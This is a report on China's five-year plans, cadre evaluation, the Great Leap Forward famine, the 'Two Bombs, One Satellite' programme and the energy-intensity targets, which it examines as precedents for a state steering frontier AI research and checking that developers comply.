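# China's five-year plans and industrial policy as a precedent for national governance of frontier AI

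## How China's five-year plans set and enforce targets

China's five-year plans are national outlines of economic and social goals. The legislature approves a new outline every five years, and ministries and local governments then write many smaller plans to carry it out. The first plan began in 1953, and Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) counts 14 completed plans. Lawmakers approved the 15th, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026.

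China's five-year plans bear on whether a state could set the pace and direction of frontier AI research (work on the most capable general-purpose models) and know that developers had obeyed. A government might change the course of a technology (steering) but have no evidence, except from the people being judged, that anyone met its targets or kept to its limits (verification). Its leaders could then believe they had slowed research that had continued in secret.

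China is the obvious place to look for evidence because no other large economy has set itself numerical targets for so long, and few have tied the careers of so many officials to them. The targets cover industries and technologies as well as growth, and over seven decades governments have met some, missed others and reported false figures for some. One caution is that the plans affect firms only through government officials, and private firms build most frontier AI in both China and the United States.

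### From output orders to guidance

In a Soviet-style economy, planners decide how much steel a mill makes, which factories receive it and at what price. Chinese planners no longer run most of the economy that way. *China's State-Led Market Reform and Competitiveness Agenda*, a chapter of the 2015 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, opens by calling "Soviet-style, top-down planning" a hallmark of China's economic and political system, but that description fits the 1950s better than the present.

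In 1991 the economist Wu Jinglian distinguished two meanings of "plan", as Naughton (2013) reports in *The Return of Planning in China*. The first is a mechanism for allocating resources, which takes the place of a market and cannot coexist with one. The second is a coordinated set of policies aimed at an outcome, which agencies pursue with taxes, spending, credit or regulation while firms continue to buy and sell as they choose. China gave up the first kind of planning gradually in the 1980s and decisively in 1993. Naughton regards this as the most important single element in the economic transformation of those decades.

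*The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (Heilmann and Melton, 2013) argues that the Chinese government rebuilt planning for a market economy and kept it at the centre of nearly all policymaking. The five-year plans continued, but since the 11th plan (2006–2010) their official name has used *guihua*, which suggests guidance, instead of *jihua*, the command-economy term.

Some targets in the newer plans are labelled "binding", and Naughton asks "but upon whom?" The central government divides such a target into quotas for local officials, warns them of sanctions if they fail, and lets them choose how to comply. Their methods may not suit a market economy. An official who must cut energy use can offer a factory a better boiler, but he can also switch off its power. This looks to Naughton at least partly like government resource allocation. He adds, however, that numerical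 mandates also exist in economies that are not planned. California's Air Resources Board, for example, sets greenhouse gas targets for the state's eighteen major urban areas.

### The planning cycle

The Communist Party starts the process, which can begin as early as two years before a plan appears, according to China Economic Review's *China's latest five-year plan could be its last*. In the autumn before the five years start, the Party's Central Committee typically approves a proposal that outlines the plan.

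The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, then leads the drafting of the outline under the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Naughton's summary, the economist Hu Angang describes four successive rounds of consultation. Xinhua reported that the authorities also held a monthlong online consultation for the 15th plan, which drew more than 3.11 million responses. The National People's Congress, the legislature, votes on the draft in March of the plan's first year.

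Sub-plans follow over months or years. By 24 September 2026, *Interactive*, a tracker for the climate news site Carbon Brief (Patel and Liu, 2026), had listed 72 national sub-plans, on subjects from coal and electric vehicles to accounting methods and tourism. An unknown number are still to come. Provinces, cities and counties also write their own outlines, so the full set is far larger than the national list.

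The outline of the 15th five-year plan sets a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 17% between 2025 and 2030, and other plans repeat this target or add related ones. *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that several ministries repeated the figure in a national climate plan in July 2026. *Building on green gains, roadmap charts next five years* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a separate plan that adds binding environmental targets. Energy planners set a narrower goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by more than 10%.

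A target can pass down this chain intact and still constrain little. *Beyond the headline targets* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), estimates that if electricity generation grows 5% a year, the power sector could meet its goal and still emit roughly 15% more in 2030 than in 2025. Other goals have no number. Patel and Liu list "major progress" in Earth system forecasting among the primary goals of the national meteorological plan, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that an official had missed it.

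Under the target responsibility system, the central government divides a binding target among the provinces, each province divides its share among its cities, and each city divides its share among its counties. Each government answers to the one above for its own share. China has used this system for energy intensity and carbon intensity (energy use and carbon emissions per unit of GDP) since 2007, according to *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* (2020). The article finds that politics influences both how governments set the shares and how they carry them out, and describes the result in its subtitle as "neither fair nor efficient".

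Planners also break the five-year targets into yearly ones, and the NDRC reports on progress to the legislature's standing committee. Xinhua's *China striving to ensure good start to 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) describes one such report, given on 25 August 2026 by Wang Changlin, a deputy head of the NDRC, which had led the drafting of the 15th plan. Wang told the committee that growth, employment, prices and foreign trade were in line with expectations.

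The State Council organises a mid-term evaluation halfway through the period and a final one near the end, which goes to the legislature with the draft of the next plan. Heilmann and Melton say that mid-course evaluations, introduced with the newer style of planning, are one reason China escaped the rigidity of older planned economies. They allow leaders to notice that a goal has gone wrong and change it. The evaluations are less useful as proof of compliance, because the government is assessing itself. The 15th outline opens by stating that the main goals of the 14th plan "have been accomplished with success".

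Cadre evaluation, the Communist Party's appraisal of officials, gives the plans their force because promotion depends on it. Evaluators include plan targets in the criteria for judging a mayor or county chief, and the results affect the official's bonuses and career. In one county in Hubei province in 2016, 40% of each leading official's score came directly from the results of the organisation under him. Heilmann and Melton conclude in *规划*, the Chinese version of their article, that planning runs along the administrative hierarchy but that cadre evaluation determines how effective it is. They consider this the essential difference between China and the other East Asian states that steered their own development.

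The economist Zhou Li'an calls the arrangement a political tournament. Officials of similar rank compete for promotion on simple numbers, so they work hard on whatever the numbers cover. *Two Sessions* (2026), by the consultancy China Policy, summarises his more recent view that the race for growth has become a contest over many objectives, in which an environmental or safety failure acts as a veto, cancelling success elsewhere. Some officials excel at everything, while others "lie flat", doing as little as they can. Zhou also thinks that democracies could hardly reproduce such a tournament, though their central governments may offer rewards for particular projects.

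### Binding and anticipatory targets

The 11th plan divided the national indicators into binding and anticipatory targets, and later plans have kept this distinction. Central authorities divide binding targets among governments and officials, who are accountable for meeting them. Anticipatory targets, also translated as "indicative" or "expected", are levels the state expects the economy to reach and encourages through policy, without assigning them to anyone.

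The 15th plan has 20 indicators. This report takes their wording from EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a technical-assistance project on Chinese law.

| Area | Indicator | Goal for 2026–2030 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | GDP growth | Within a "reasonable range", set yearly | Anticipatory |
| Economy | Growth of labour productivity | Faster than GDP | Anticipatory |
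| Economy | Urban share of population | 71% | Anticipatory |
| Innovation | Growth of research and development spending | Above 7% a year | Anticipatory |
| Innovation | High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | Above 22 | Anticipatory |
| Innovation | Core digital industries as share of GDP | 12.5% | Anticipatory |
| Wellbeing | Urban unemployment | Below 5.5% | Anticipatory |
| Wellbeing | Growth of disposable income per person | In step with GDP | Anticipatory |
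| Wellbeing | Average schooling of working-age people | 11.7 years | Binding |
| Wellbeing | Physicians and nurses per 1,000 people | 3.7 and 5.1 | Anticipatory |
| Wellbeing | Nursing beds as share of beds in elderly care | 73% | Anticipatory |
| Wellbeing | Nursery enrolment under age 3 | Up 6 percentage points | Anticipatory |
| Wellbeing | Life expectancy | 80 years | Anticipatory |
| Environment | Carbon dioxide per unit of GDP | Down 17% | Binding |
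| Environment | Non-fossil share of energy use | 25% | Binding |
| Environment | Fine particles in city air, per cubic metre | Below 27 micrograms | Binding |
| Environment | Surface water of Grade III or better | 85% | Binding |
| Environment | Forest cover | 25.8% | Binding |
| Security | Grain production capacity | About 725 million tonnes | Binding |
| Security | Energy production capacity | 5.8 billion tonnes of standard coal | Binding |

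Eight of the 20 indicators are binding. They cover schooling, the environment, food and energy, where governments provide the service themselves or have direct power over those who do. All three innovation indicators are anticipatory. None of the 20 measures AI specifically, although the outline has a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data.

Chapter 62 of the outline treats the two kinds of indicator differently. For binding indicators, and for tasks in public services, environmental protection and security, responsibility "will be effectively broken down and assigned". For anticipatory indicators, and for tasks in industrial development, the state promises to create "a favorable policy, institutional, and legal environment". China's planners have therefore chosen to encourage technology rather than command it, and anyone who cites the plans as a model for giving orders to AI laboratories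 needs to account for that choice.

This approach makes sense. Naughton contrasts a promise to do something with one's own money and powers, such as building 36 million affordable homes, with a promise to compel somebody else. A provincial governor can plant trees but cannot invent anything, and if his career depended on patents, he could most easily get more of them by paying people to file. The innovation targets are also all minimums that the state hopes to reach, such as for research spending or patents. None of them limits a technology or steers research away from a dangerous line of work. Even the binding carbon target only limits emissions relative to GDP. CREA notes that the plan has no absolute cap on national emissions, which can keep growing if the economy grows fast enough.

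Some of the targets are modest. Research spending rose 9.1% in 2025, so a 7% floor would allow growth to slow. The concentration of fine particles was 28 micrograms per cubic metre in 2025 and must fall below 27. The official cut in carbon intensity from 2020 to 2025 was 17.7%, slightly more than the target for the next five years, though CREA puts it at only 12.4% under the definition in force when the previous plan began. Meeting targets like these does not necessarily mean the government changed the outcome, since the same results might have occurred without them.

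A target's label, binding or anticipatory, is a poor guide to how much pressure officials face to meet it. The GDP growth target is anticipatory, but for many years it was among the targets that mattered most to local officials. SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, traces the annual growth target down through the five tiers of government. Provinces typically set a target above the national one, and cities often go above their province, because superiors judge officials partly on whether they meet or beat their growth targets. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found in *Taming Cycles* that these local targets rise fast in booms and come down slowly in slowdowns. This difference has pushed local governments to intervene more in the economy, particularly since 2010. An anticipatory target can therefore strongly influence officials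 if their evaluators care about it, while a binding target that evaluators ignore presumably would not.

### What the 2026 planning law adds

On 12 March 2026, the day it approved the 15th plan, the National People's Congress also passed the National Development Planning Law, the first statute on how to draft, approve and carry out five-year plans. Much of its content was already practice. *NPC 2026* (2026), by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, traces that content to a 2018 joint opinion of the Party and the State Council, a 2021 decision on legislative oversight, and custom. According to the site, the main novelty is that the law gives detailed roles to Party documents and institutions, which no earlier Chinese statute had done.

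*Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) compares the law's final text with three drafts. Under the law, the State Council draws up the plan based on the Central Committee's recommendations (article 7). A published plan can be changed only if the State Council proposes the change, the Party leadership agrees and the legislature's standing committee approves it (articles 20 and 21). The annual plan must break the main indicators down by year (article 23). Provinces must submit their draft outlines to the planning agency, so that they fit the national plan, and file the approved versions with the agency (article 36).

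China Policy reads the law as an attempt to take discretion away from ministries and local governments. Plans used to shift when leaders changed, and ambitious local leaders borrowed heavily for showy projects outside any plan. In a 2026 campaign on the "correct view of political achievement", which has the same purpose, the Party tells officials to prefer durable results to visible ones.

The law contains few provisions on enforcement. Article 34 makes results under the plan an "important reference" in judging how regions and departments have done their duty. Article 35 makes officials liable for abusing their power, neglecting their duties or bending the rules for private ends, but it does not list missing a target. None of the 38 articles uses the terms "binding indicator" or "anticipatory indicator", so the distinction that decides who answers for what still rests on the plan itself and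 on Party practice. China Policy writes that failure to execute a plan now carries legal penalties, which seems to overstate article 35, and it concedes that the standards for punishing unauthorised changes are too vague to be effective.

The law provides for little independent checking. The planning agency, together with other departments, monitors the plan and does the detailed work on both evaluations (articles 28 and 32). Audit and supervisory bodies also have a role within their own remits (article 33). The Party leadership must agree to the mid-term report before legislators see it.

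It is less clear whether the public will see that report. The April 2025 draft did not require its publication, but the next two drafts plainly did. Article 30 of the final version requires the report to be made public "in an appropriate manner", together with the standing committee's comments and the State Council's response to them, but does not name the body that must release them. Analysts disagree about whether the law strengthens oversight. China Policy's *National Development Planning Law* (2026) lists publication of the mid-term report among the ways the law strengthens monitoring, while Trivium China's *New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026) gives the opposite reading in its headline.

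### Why orders go wrong, and when they work

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal–agent problem. A principal wants something done and has to rely on an agent that knows more about the work and has its own aims. The principal cannot watch everything, so it picks an indicator and rewards the agent based on it. The agent then works on the indicator, whether or not that serves the principal's purpose.

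Naughton explains that this forces a trade-off, because it is difficult to find indicators that are both easy to observe and a close fit to the real goal. In the 11th plan, planners wanted growth that relied more on knowledge and did less damage to the environment. They could not observe that directly, so they set a target for energy use per unit of GDP, which they could observe and break down to individual factories. Officials came close to the target, according to official statistics, but the pattern of growth did not change.

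In China, this principal-agent problem occurs at every level of government. A county chief is an agent of the city, and the city's leaders are agents of the province. Officials at each level may pass on a false number from the county because it makes them look better too. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* reports that some officials who think their quota is unfair or impossible take drastic and costly measures to meet it, while others shirk or invent data, despite increased monitoring and verification. An AI company would also be an agent, but it knows far more about its own models than any ministry does, and its managers don't depend on the Party for promotion.

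None of this makes targets useless. A target has a fair chance of working as intended when five conditions hold:

- capacity: those responsible have the money, legal powers and skill to bring the result about;
- incentives: they gain by success and lose by failure, enough to outweigh whatever else they want;
- measurability: someone can express the result as a number, or at least as a fact, without great dispute;
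- transparency: superiors can see what really happened, and not only what their subordinates chose to report;
- focus: the targets are few enough that officials do not have to sacrifice one to reach another.

Verifying a target depends on transparency, which is easy to confuse with measurability. Coal consumption is measurable, since coal can be weighed, but it is not transparent if the only people weighing it are mine owners and local officials with reason to hide part of the output. Local governments hid some output around 2000, when Beijing was closing small and dangerous mines.

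Incentives can do harm when officials lack the capacity to meet a target honestly, because they then have strong reasons to cheat. Keeping the number of binding targets small is also hard, because every ministry would like its own goal to be binding. Heilmann and Melton count eight binding targets in the 11th plan and sixteen in the 12th.

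## The Great Leap Forward and the atomic bomb

Between 1958 and 1964 the Chinese state mobilised the country for the Great Leap Forward and a nuclear weapons programme at the same time. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to multiply farm and factory output within a few years, led to the deadliest famine in history, while the weapons programme produced a working atomic bomb. The same small group of leaders ordered both, in a poor country where the state already controlled nearly all farms and factories.

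### From false harvests to famine

By the late 1950s collectives had replaced family farms, and the government had banned private trade in grain. Each autumn, in what officials called procurement, it took a quota of grain from every collective to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and build up reserves. Villagers lived on what remained until the next harvest.

The Leap's targets had little to do with capacity. In 1958 leaders called for 10.7 million tonnes of steel, double the previous year's output, and villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces to supply it. In farming, Mao bypassed the central planners and pressed local officials directly, according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025). The officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "satellites", and the *People's Daily* printed hundreds of articles celebrating them. Added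 together, the local reports overstated the national grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and by 59% in 1959.

The central government told officials to procure 80 to 90% of any surplus, so a county that had overstated its harvest had to deliver grain as if the reported surplus existed. When counties fell short, officials accused farmers of hiding grain, ransacked homes and withheld rations. The state took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although the harvest was 13% smaller.

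Village grain stores ran out in early 1960. Estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, by which time a large share of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain back to the countryside and importing more than it exported. Grain output, like coal output, could be measured but was not transparent.

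### Quotas that could not follow the harvest

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the procurement system would have caused deaths even if every official had told the truth, so lying may not explain the whole famine.

They calculate that the countryside in 19 provinces, with 77% of the population, kept about 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest after procurement. Their calculation uses official figures that statisticians corrected after Mao's death. They put the minimum for survival at 804 calories and the amount needed for heavy labour and healthy children at 1,871. If the average village had enough, the famine must have come from a very unequal distribution of food among villages.

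During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, although in normal years the two had no clear relation. Because Leap-era harvest figures are suspect, Meng and colleagues estimated famine-year output from weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors affected output in other years. As a second check, they used the 1990 census, in which a small number of survivors born in a given year indicates many infant deaths or few births. Across 511 counties, those with good conditions for grain had unusually few survivors born in the famine years, even when compared only with other counties in the same province.

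Their explanation is that the quotas could not adjust. Officials set procurement in advance from past output. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so the figures behind a quota were usually at least two years old. Quotas were also progressive, taking a larger share from more productive places. The economists illustrate the result with an imaginary country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. One year in five is bad and cuts both harvests by 20%. The planner knows the odds and sets fixed quotas that would give everyone equal food on average.

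| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, good year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest, bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Food left, good year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left, bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country still has 336 tons and needs only 300. Even though nobody in the example lies or wishes anyone harm, people starve in region A, which has the best land, because its quota stays the same when its harvest falls by 50 tons.

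To test this on real provinces, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest planners would have expected from each one by projecting its output from two years earlier at its recent growth rate. They then compared this estimate with the actual harvest. Between 1954 and 1964, death rates were higher when the harvest fell further short of the estimate. Where there was no shortfall, the model predicts 10.3 deaths per thousand people, close to the rate just before the famine. By these estimates, the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths, and other causes, including false reports, account for the rest.

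County data support this account less strongly than the provincial figures do. He and Wu use grain productivity as a control variable, and its link with famine deaths is positive but too weak to distinguish from zero. They also find that during the Leap, the risk of a county keeping less than 165 kilograms of grain per person, roughly an adult's minimum ration, rose less in productive counties. The model implies the reverse. However, they did not set out to test the model, and they measure productivity differently. They also find much less food in the villages. The average county fell below 165 kilograms per person during the famine, while the figure of 2,329 calories a day is equivalent to about 237 kilograms a year.

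Rigid quotas were meant to stop collectives from under-reporting their harvests to keep more grain, as they had often done. If a quota doesn't depend on this year's report, a collective has no reason to falsify it. But such a quota also stays the same when a collective truthfully reports a bad harvest. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders at a meeting in Lushan that famine was possible. They did not believe him, and the state ignored his warning when it procured grain that autumn.

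### Ambition and fear

Officials could have reported bad harvests honestly, and some must have known what would follow if they did not. Ambition is one explanation for their silence. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. They found that the alternates took about 3% more in excess procurement, and attributed almost 17% of the excess death rate to political rank.

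Scholars cited this result widely, and Meng and colleagues repeat it, but it is no longer safe to use. In a 2023 notice, the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned that *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* may contain errors "that make the core findings unreliable". The original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung had already compared officials just above and just below the line between the two ranks, and found a gap in procurement three times as large. That design is stronger, but Kung was also one of the two researchers behind the earlier article. It is plausible that ambition drove procurement, but the size of the effect is unknown.

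There is better evidence that fear contributed to excessive grain procurement. In 1957 the Party had branded nearly half a million people, many of them officials, as "rightists", and criticism of grain procurement was one of the main grounds. In local histories, He and Wu found the number of victims for 1,389 counties. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to have excessive procurement than one with 55, and its famine death rate was about 8% higher. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain, show no such relation.

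The researchers also compared counties on either side of a civil war front line. The side that the Communists had taken later had both a harsher purge and more deaths in 1960. Their evidence on lying is weaker. Counties with harsher purges announced more record yields in the *People's Daily*, but for one of the two measures of the purge, this result only just passes a loose statistical test.

If this account is right, the leadership had destroyed its source of information a year before the Leap began. It had sent able statisticians for re-education, and every official who kept his post had seen what happened to people who questioned the grain figures.

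### A plan for science

In January 1955, the Party decided to build an atomic bomb. According to the National Security Archive, Mao told the Politburo in April 1956 that China needed one if it did not want other countries to bully it. The decision gave urgency to a wider science and technology plan for 1956 to 1967. *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War* (Wang, 2015) reconstructs the plan's history.

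Wang describes the plan as a compromise between leaders who disagreed about whether to trust scientists, many of whom had trained in the West. Chinese accounts usually present it as the work of a far-sighted leadership. V. A. Kovda, a Soviet adviser to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the first proposal. About 600 specialists then lived in a Beijing hotel for four to five months and turned suggestions from some 1,000 scientists into a list of tasks. Planners chose the tasks according to the state's needs rather than the interests of each discipline. Scientists feared for basic research, and with the support of the premier, Zhou Enlai, they got one of the final 57 tasks devoted to it.

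Planners singled out the bomb, guided missiles and four supporting fields (electronics, automation, semiconductors and computers) for emergency measures, and the Academy founded new institutes for them the same year. They also settled a dispute over whether missiles or aircraft should come first. Qian Xuesen, an engineer who had recently returned from the United States, persuaded them that missiles would be quicker, because a missile flies only once and its materials need not last.

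China also used the plan to ask the Soviet Union for help. In 1957 it sent the plan to Moscow, where about 700 Soviet specialists reviewed it and wrote some 1,200 pages of comments.

### Soviet help and its end

Soviet support depended on Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted Mao's backing in his fight for control in Moscow. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) shows from Chinese and Russian archives that in 1954 he agreed to help only with peaceful nuclear energy. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), helped find uranium and trained Chinese specialists. After Mao supported Khrushchev against his rivals in 1957, the aid grew to include uranium enrichment, warhead design and missiles.

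In 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev concluded that Mao was too belligerent to have the bomb. In June 1959 he withheld a model bomb he had promised for teaching, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left. The Chinese named their project 596, after the year and month of the broken promise. Shen and Xia judge that the withdrawal slowed the work considerably but came too late to stop it, since China already had the base of a nuclear industry.

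China then moved people and equipment into the programme by decree. On 16 July 1961, while the famine continued, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) ordered other departments to give up what the nuclear ministry needed. The order covered 86 senior scientific and technical staff, 14 directors and Party secretaries of factories and mines, two technical schools, a shaft-digging team from the coal ministry, a hospital in Beijing and a large sanatorium. The directors and Party secretaries were to be in place before October. The order also classed all the ministry's freight as military transport.

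In November 1962 the Party created the Central Special Commission, under Zhou, to run the whole effort. Its 15 members included seven vice-premiers and the heads of the main ministries and agencies involved, so it could settle a dispute between two ministries in one meeting. Members were still discussing nuclear priorities with the physicist Zhu Guangya in 1978 and 1979, according to NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

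China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first full hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. On 24 April 1970 it put a satellite into orbit that broadcast the song "The East Is Red". The Chinese call these achievements "Two Bombs, One Satellite".

### Why the orders worked

One reason is that the state was the only buyer of the bomb and wanted very few, so price hardly mattered and nobody had to persuade the public to use it. A second is that the United States had shown in 1945 that a bomb was possible. Chinese scientists faced hard engineering problems, but they knew a solution existed, and they had several years of Soviet instruction. *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018), a page by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, calls the project mostly independent but adds that it benefited greatly from Soviet support and Western sources.

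The scientists also worked for the state, which could post them to a plateau in Qinghai and keep them there, and which paid them well to stay. Finally, nobody could fake the result. A county could report a harvest that did not exist, but if the bomb had failed, the people who ordered it would have seen the test tower still standing. Foreigners could detect the explosion, and radio listeners abroad could pick up the song broadcast by the satellite.

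The Great Leap shared some of these advantages. The state was the only legal buyer of grain and controlled farmers at least as tightly as physicists, so those two conditions do not guarantee success. The sharper differences from the bomb project are that nobody had ever shown the Leap's yields to be possible, and that local officials could invent yield figures. Focus also mattered. The Leap's enthusiasm spread to the missile programme and did not work there either. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, recalled that "everyone wanted to go into space, with their own rocket models".

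The short chain of command probably helped keep people honest during the nine years before the final test, which the test alone could not do. According to ThePrint, Premier Zhou allowed only eight people to know the timing of the 1964 test. When a new weather forecast threatened the schedule, Zhang Aiping, the general in charge at the site, sent his assistant to Beijing to propose a delay. The bad news reached Zhou through one messenger, whereas news of a bad harvest had to pass through the county, prefecture and province first.

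Outsiders could verify the explosion much more easily than the work that led to it. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963) reports substantial gaps in what the Americans knew, although they had aerial photographs and believed they had found a plutonium reactor. Analysts thought the reactor had not run long enough to supply a bomb, and they could not identify another source in China. The bomb instead used uranium from an enrichment plant in Lanzhou.

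### The costs and the cancelled projects

The obvious objection is that people remember the bomb because it worked. China has also encouraged them to remember it. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Bomb is Back*, an essay on three books about the programme, that since the late 1990s the Party has promoted a "Two Bombs, One Satellite" spirit and held up the weapons scientists as model patriots.

China kept spending on the programme through the famine, over the objections of many officials. Between 1965 and 1979 the programme reportedly took more than half of all military research and development money. The American estimate of 1963 describes a broad effort that drew scarce scientists and equipment away from the rest of the economy, though nobody can say what those resources would have achieved elsewhere. Commanders never told the soldiers who supported the test site about the danger of radiation.

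The Party did not always protect its experts, either. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits the success partly to institutions that shielded the programme from Mao, an explanation that fits the years up to 1967 better than those that followed. Zhao reports that between 1969 and 1971, during the Cultural Revolution, political campaigners persecuted about 90% of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians at the nuclear research and manufacturing base. They killed its director, Wu Jilin. The bombs were ready before the worst of this persecution, which might have changed the outcome if it had come five years earlier.

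Some projects comparable to the bomb programme are largely forgotten. China abandoned a crewed spacecraft in the early 1970s and a missile-defence system in 1980. The Y-10 airliner, begun in 1970, flew ten years later but never entered airline service. Deng Xiaoping and like-minded officials stopped work on two kinds of battlefield warhead and did not deploy a neutron bomb that scientists had successfully developed in 1988. In the warhead cases, leaders changed their minds about what they wanted. The airliner is more troubling for the lesson drawn from the bomb, because it could fly but still needed customers.

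Measuring the success rate fairly would require a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew the results. The 1956 plan is such a list, and by 1963 officials believed that 50 of its 57 tasks had met their goals for 1962. However, Wang notes that the goals by then looked like the science of the 1940s, and he cites no outside check of the count. The objection therefore does not undermine the main finding that the state could direct a technology of this kind, but it does rule out any claim that such efforts usually succeed or are worth the resources they take.

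### The "whole-nation system" today

Chinese officials call this approach the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*). The central leadership picks a goal and concentrates people, money and institutions from across the country on it. The term also describes the state training of Olympic athletes, another field with few goals and public results.

Since 2019 the Party has called for a "new" whole-nation system to develop core technologies "under the conditions of a socialist market economy". In this version, the state still chooses the priorities and brings laboratories, universities and funds together, but it expects companies to do much of the work and markets to take up the results. In 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which ranks above the ministries, to direct science policy. In its October 2025 proposal for the 15th five-year plan, the Central Committee called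 for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

Most of these goods lack the features that made the bomb easy to direct. A machine tool has thousands of possible buyers, who compare it with foreign models on price and reliability. Many of the engineers work for companies and can change jobs. A ministry can announce a breakthrough in software years before anyone outside knows whether customers will choose it. A later section discusses the case for a state-run AI project, which rests on the same precedent and faces the same difficulties.

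## The energy-saving targets, 2006 to 2025

Unlike a Chinese bomb test, which foreigners could detect, energy savings cannot be observed directly. They are measured by energy intensity, the ratio of total energy use to GDP, and the government compiles both statistics. The 11th five-year plan set a binding target of cutting energy intensity by 20% between 2005 and 2010, and the government reported a cut of 19.06%. Researchers have since examined that figure, and the company reports behind it, more closely than the results of most other targets.

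The order followed a reversal in energy intensity, which fell by an average of 5% a year from 1980 to 2002 and then rose by 5% a year until 2005, according to *Assessment of China's energy-saving and emission-reduction accomplishments and opportunities* (Price, Levine and colleagues, 2011). Later plans kept the energy-intensity target but lowered it, and added a target for carbon intensity. The Center for Global Sustainability (2026) at the University of Maryland lists the five-year cuts required by each plan up to 2025. The last row of the table comes from the 15th plan.

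| Plan | Energy per unit of GDP | Carbon dioxide per unit of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Down 20% | No target |
| 2011–2015 | Down 16% | Down 17% |
| 2016–2020 | Down 15% | Down 18% |
| 2021–2025 | Down 13.5% | Down 18% |
| 2026–2030 | No binding target | Down 17% |

### Dividing the 20%

Provinces first proposed their own targets, according to *Energy and CO2 Intensity Reduction Policies in China* (Jin, Kuramochi and Asuka, 2013). If a province offered more than the national average, the NDRC accepted its proposal. If it offered less, or nothing, the NDRC negotiated a target that took account of the province's development, industries and energy supply. Twenty of the 31 provinces received a target of exactly 20%, and Hainan and Tibet received the lowest, 12%.

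Jilin began with a target of 30%, and Shanxi and Inner Mongolia with 25%. In 2008 evaluators found these targets out of reach, and all three were lowered to 22%. In September 2010 Xie Zhenhua, a deputy head of the NDRC, admitted that the provincial targets might not have reflected local conditions.

Provinces divided their shares among cities, counties and companies. The central government also ran the Top 1,000 programme for the biggest energy users. It covered 1,008 firms across nine industries, and each firm had used energy equal to more than 180,000 tonnes of coal in 2004. Together the firms accounted for about 30% of national energy use. Each firm's target was roughly proportional to its past energy use, whether or not it still had cheap ways to save energy.

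Officials and heads of state-owned firms in the programme who missed their energy targets could not receive annual honours, however well they did otherwise. Officials could also lose their jobs for false reporting. If a province missed its target, Beijing could refuse to approve investment projects there or cut its support for infrastructure, which would hurt the growth figures that officials needed for promotion.

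### Closures and power cuts

Closing old plants was a quick way to save energy. Alex Wang (2013), in *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy*, describes how officials forced thousands of outdated facilities and production lines to close. He credits cadre evaluation for the closures, since environmental law remained weak.

Some of the reported closures had not happened. The National Audit Office checked power, steel and cement companies in 20 provinces and found that 183 of them had overstated what they had shut by the end of 2009. The steel companies alone had overstated closures involving about 23 million tonnes of iron-making capacity. The audit office is part of the state, but it had not set the target and its staff would not be judged on it, so its findings are more credible than the provinces' own reports.

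The government's stimulus spending after the 2008 financial crisis then pushed energy use up again. In 2010 several provinces were running out of time to meet their targets, so local officials cut off electricity. The State Council issued an emergency order against illegal power cuts, and more than 1,000 people wrote to a page that the *People's Daily* had set up for complaints. In March 2011 the head of the NDRC, Zhang Ping, apologised in public and blamed a lack of experience.

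According to official figures, every province except Xinjiang met its target. Xinjiang achieved 8.91% against a target of 20%. Beijing went well past its target, with 26.59%, but nine provinces hit theirs exactly or exceeded them by less than 0.1 percentage points. Officials can get this close by shutting factories in December or by adjusting the statistics, and the provincial totals are not enough to tell which they did.

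### The baseline that moved

The reported national cut also depends on the starting point. Naughton explains that the old energy statistics were too low partly because local governments had hidden coal output. Those figures were still in official publications when the plan took effect. Statisticians later raised the figure for 2005 energy use by exactly 5%, and the government measured its progress from the revised figure.

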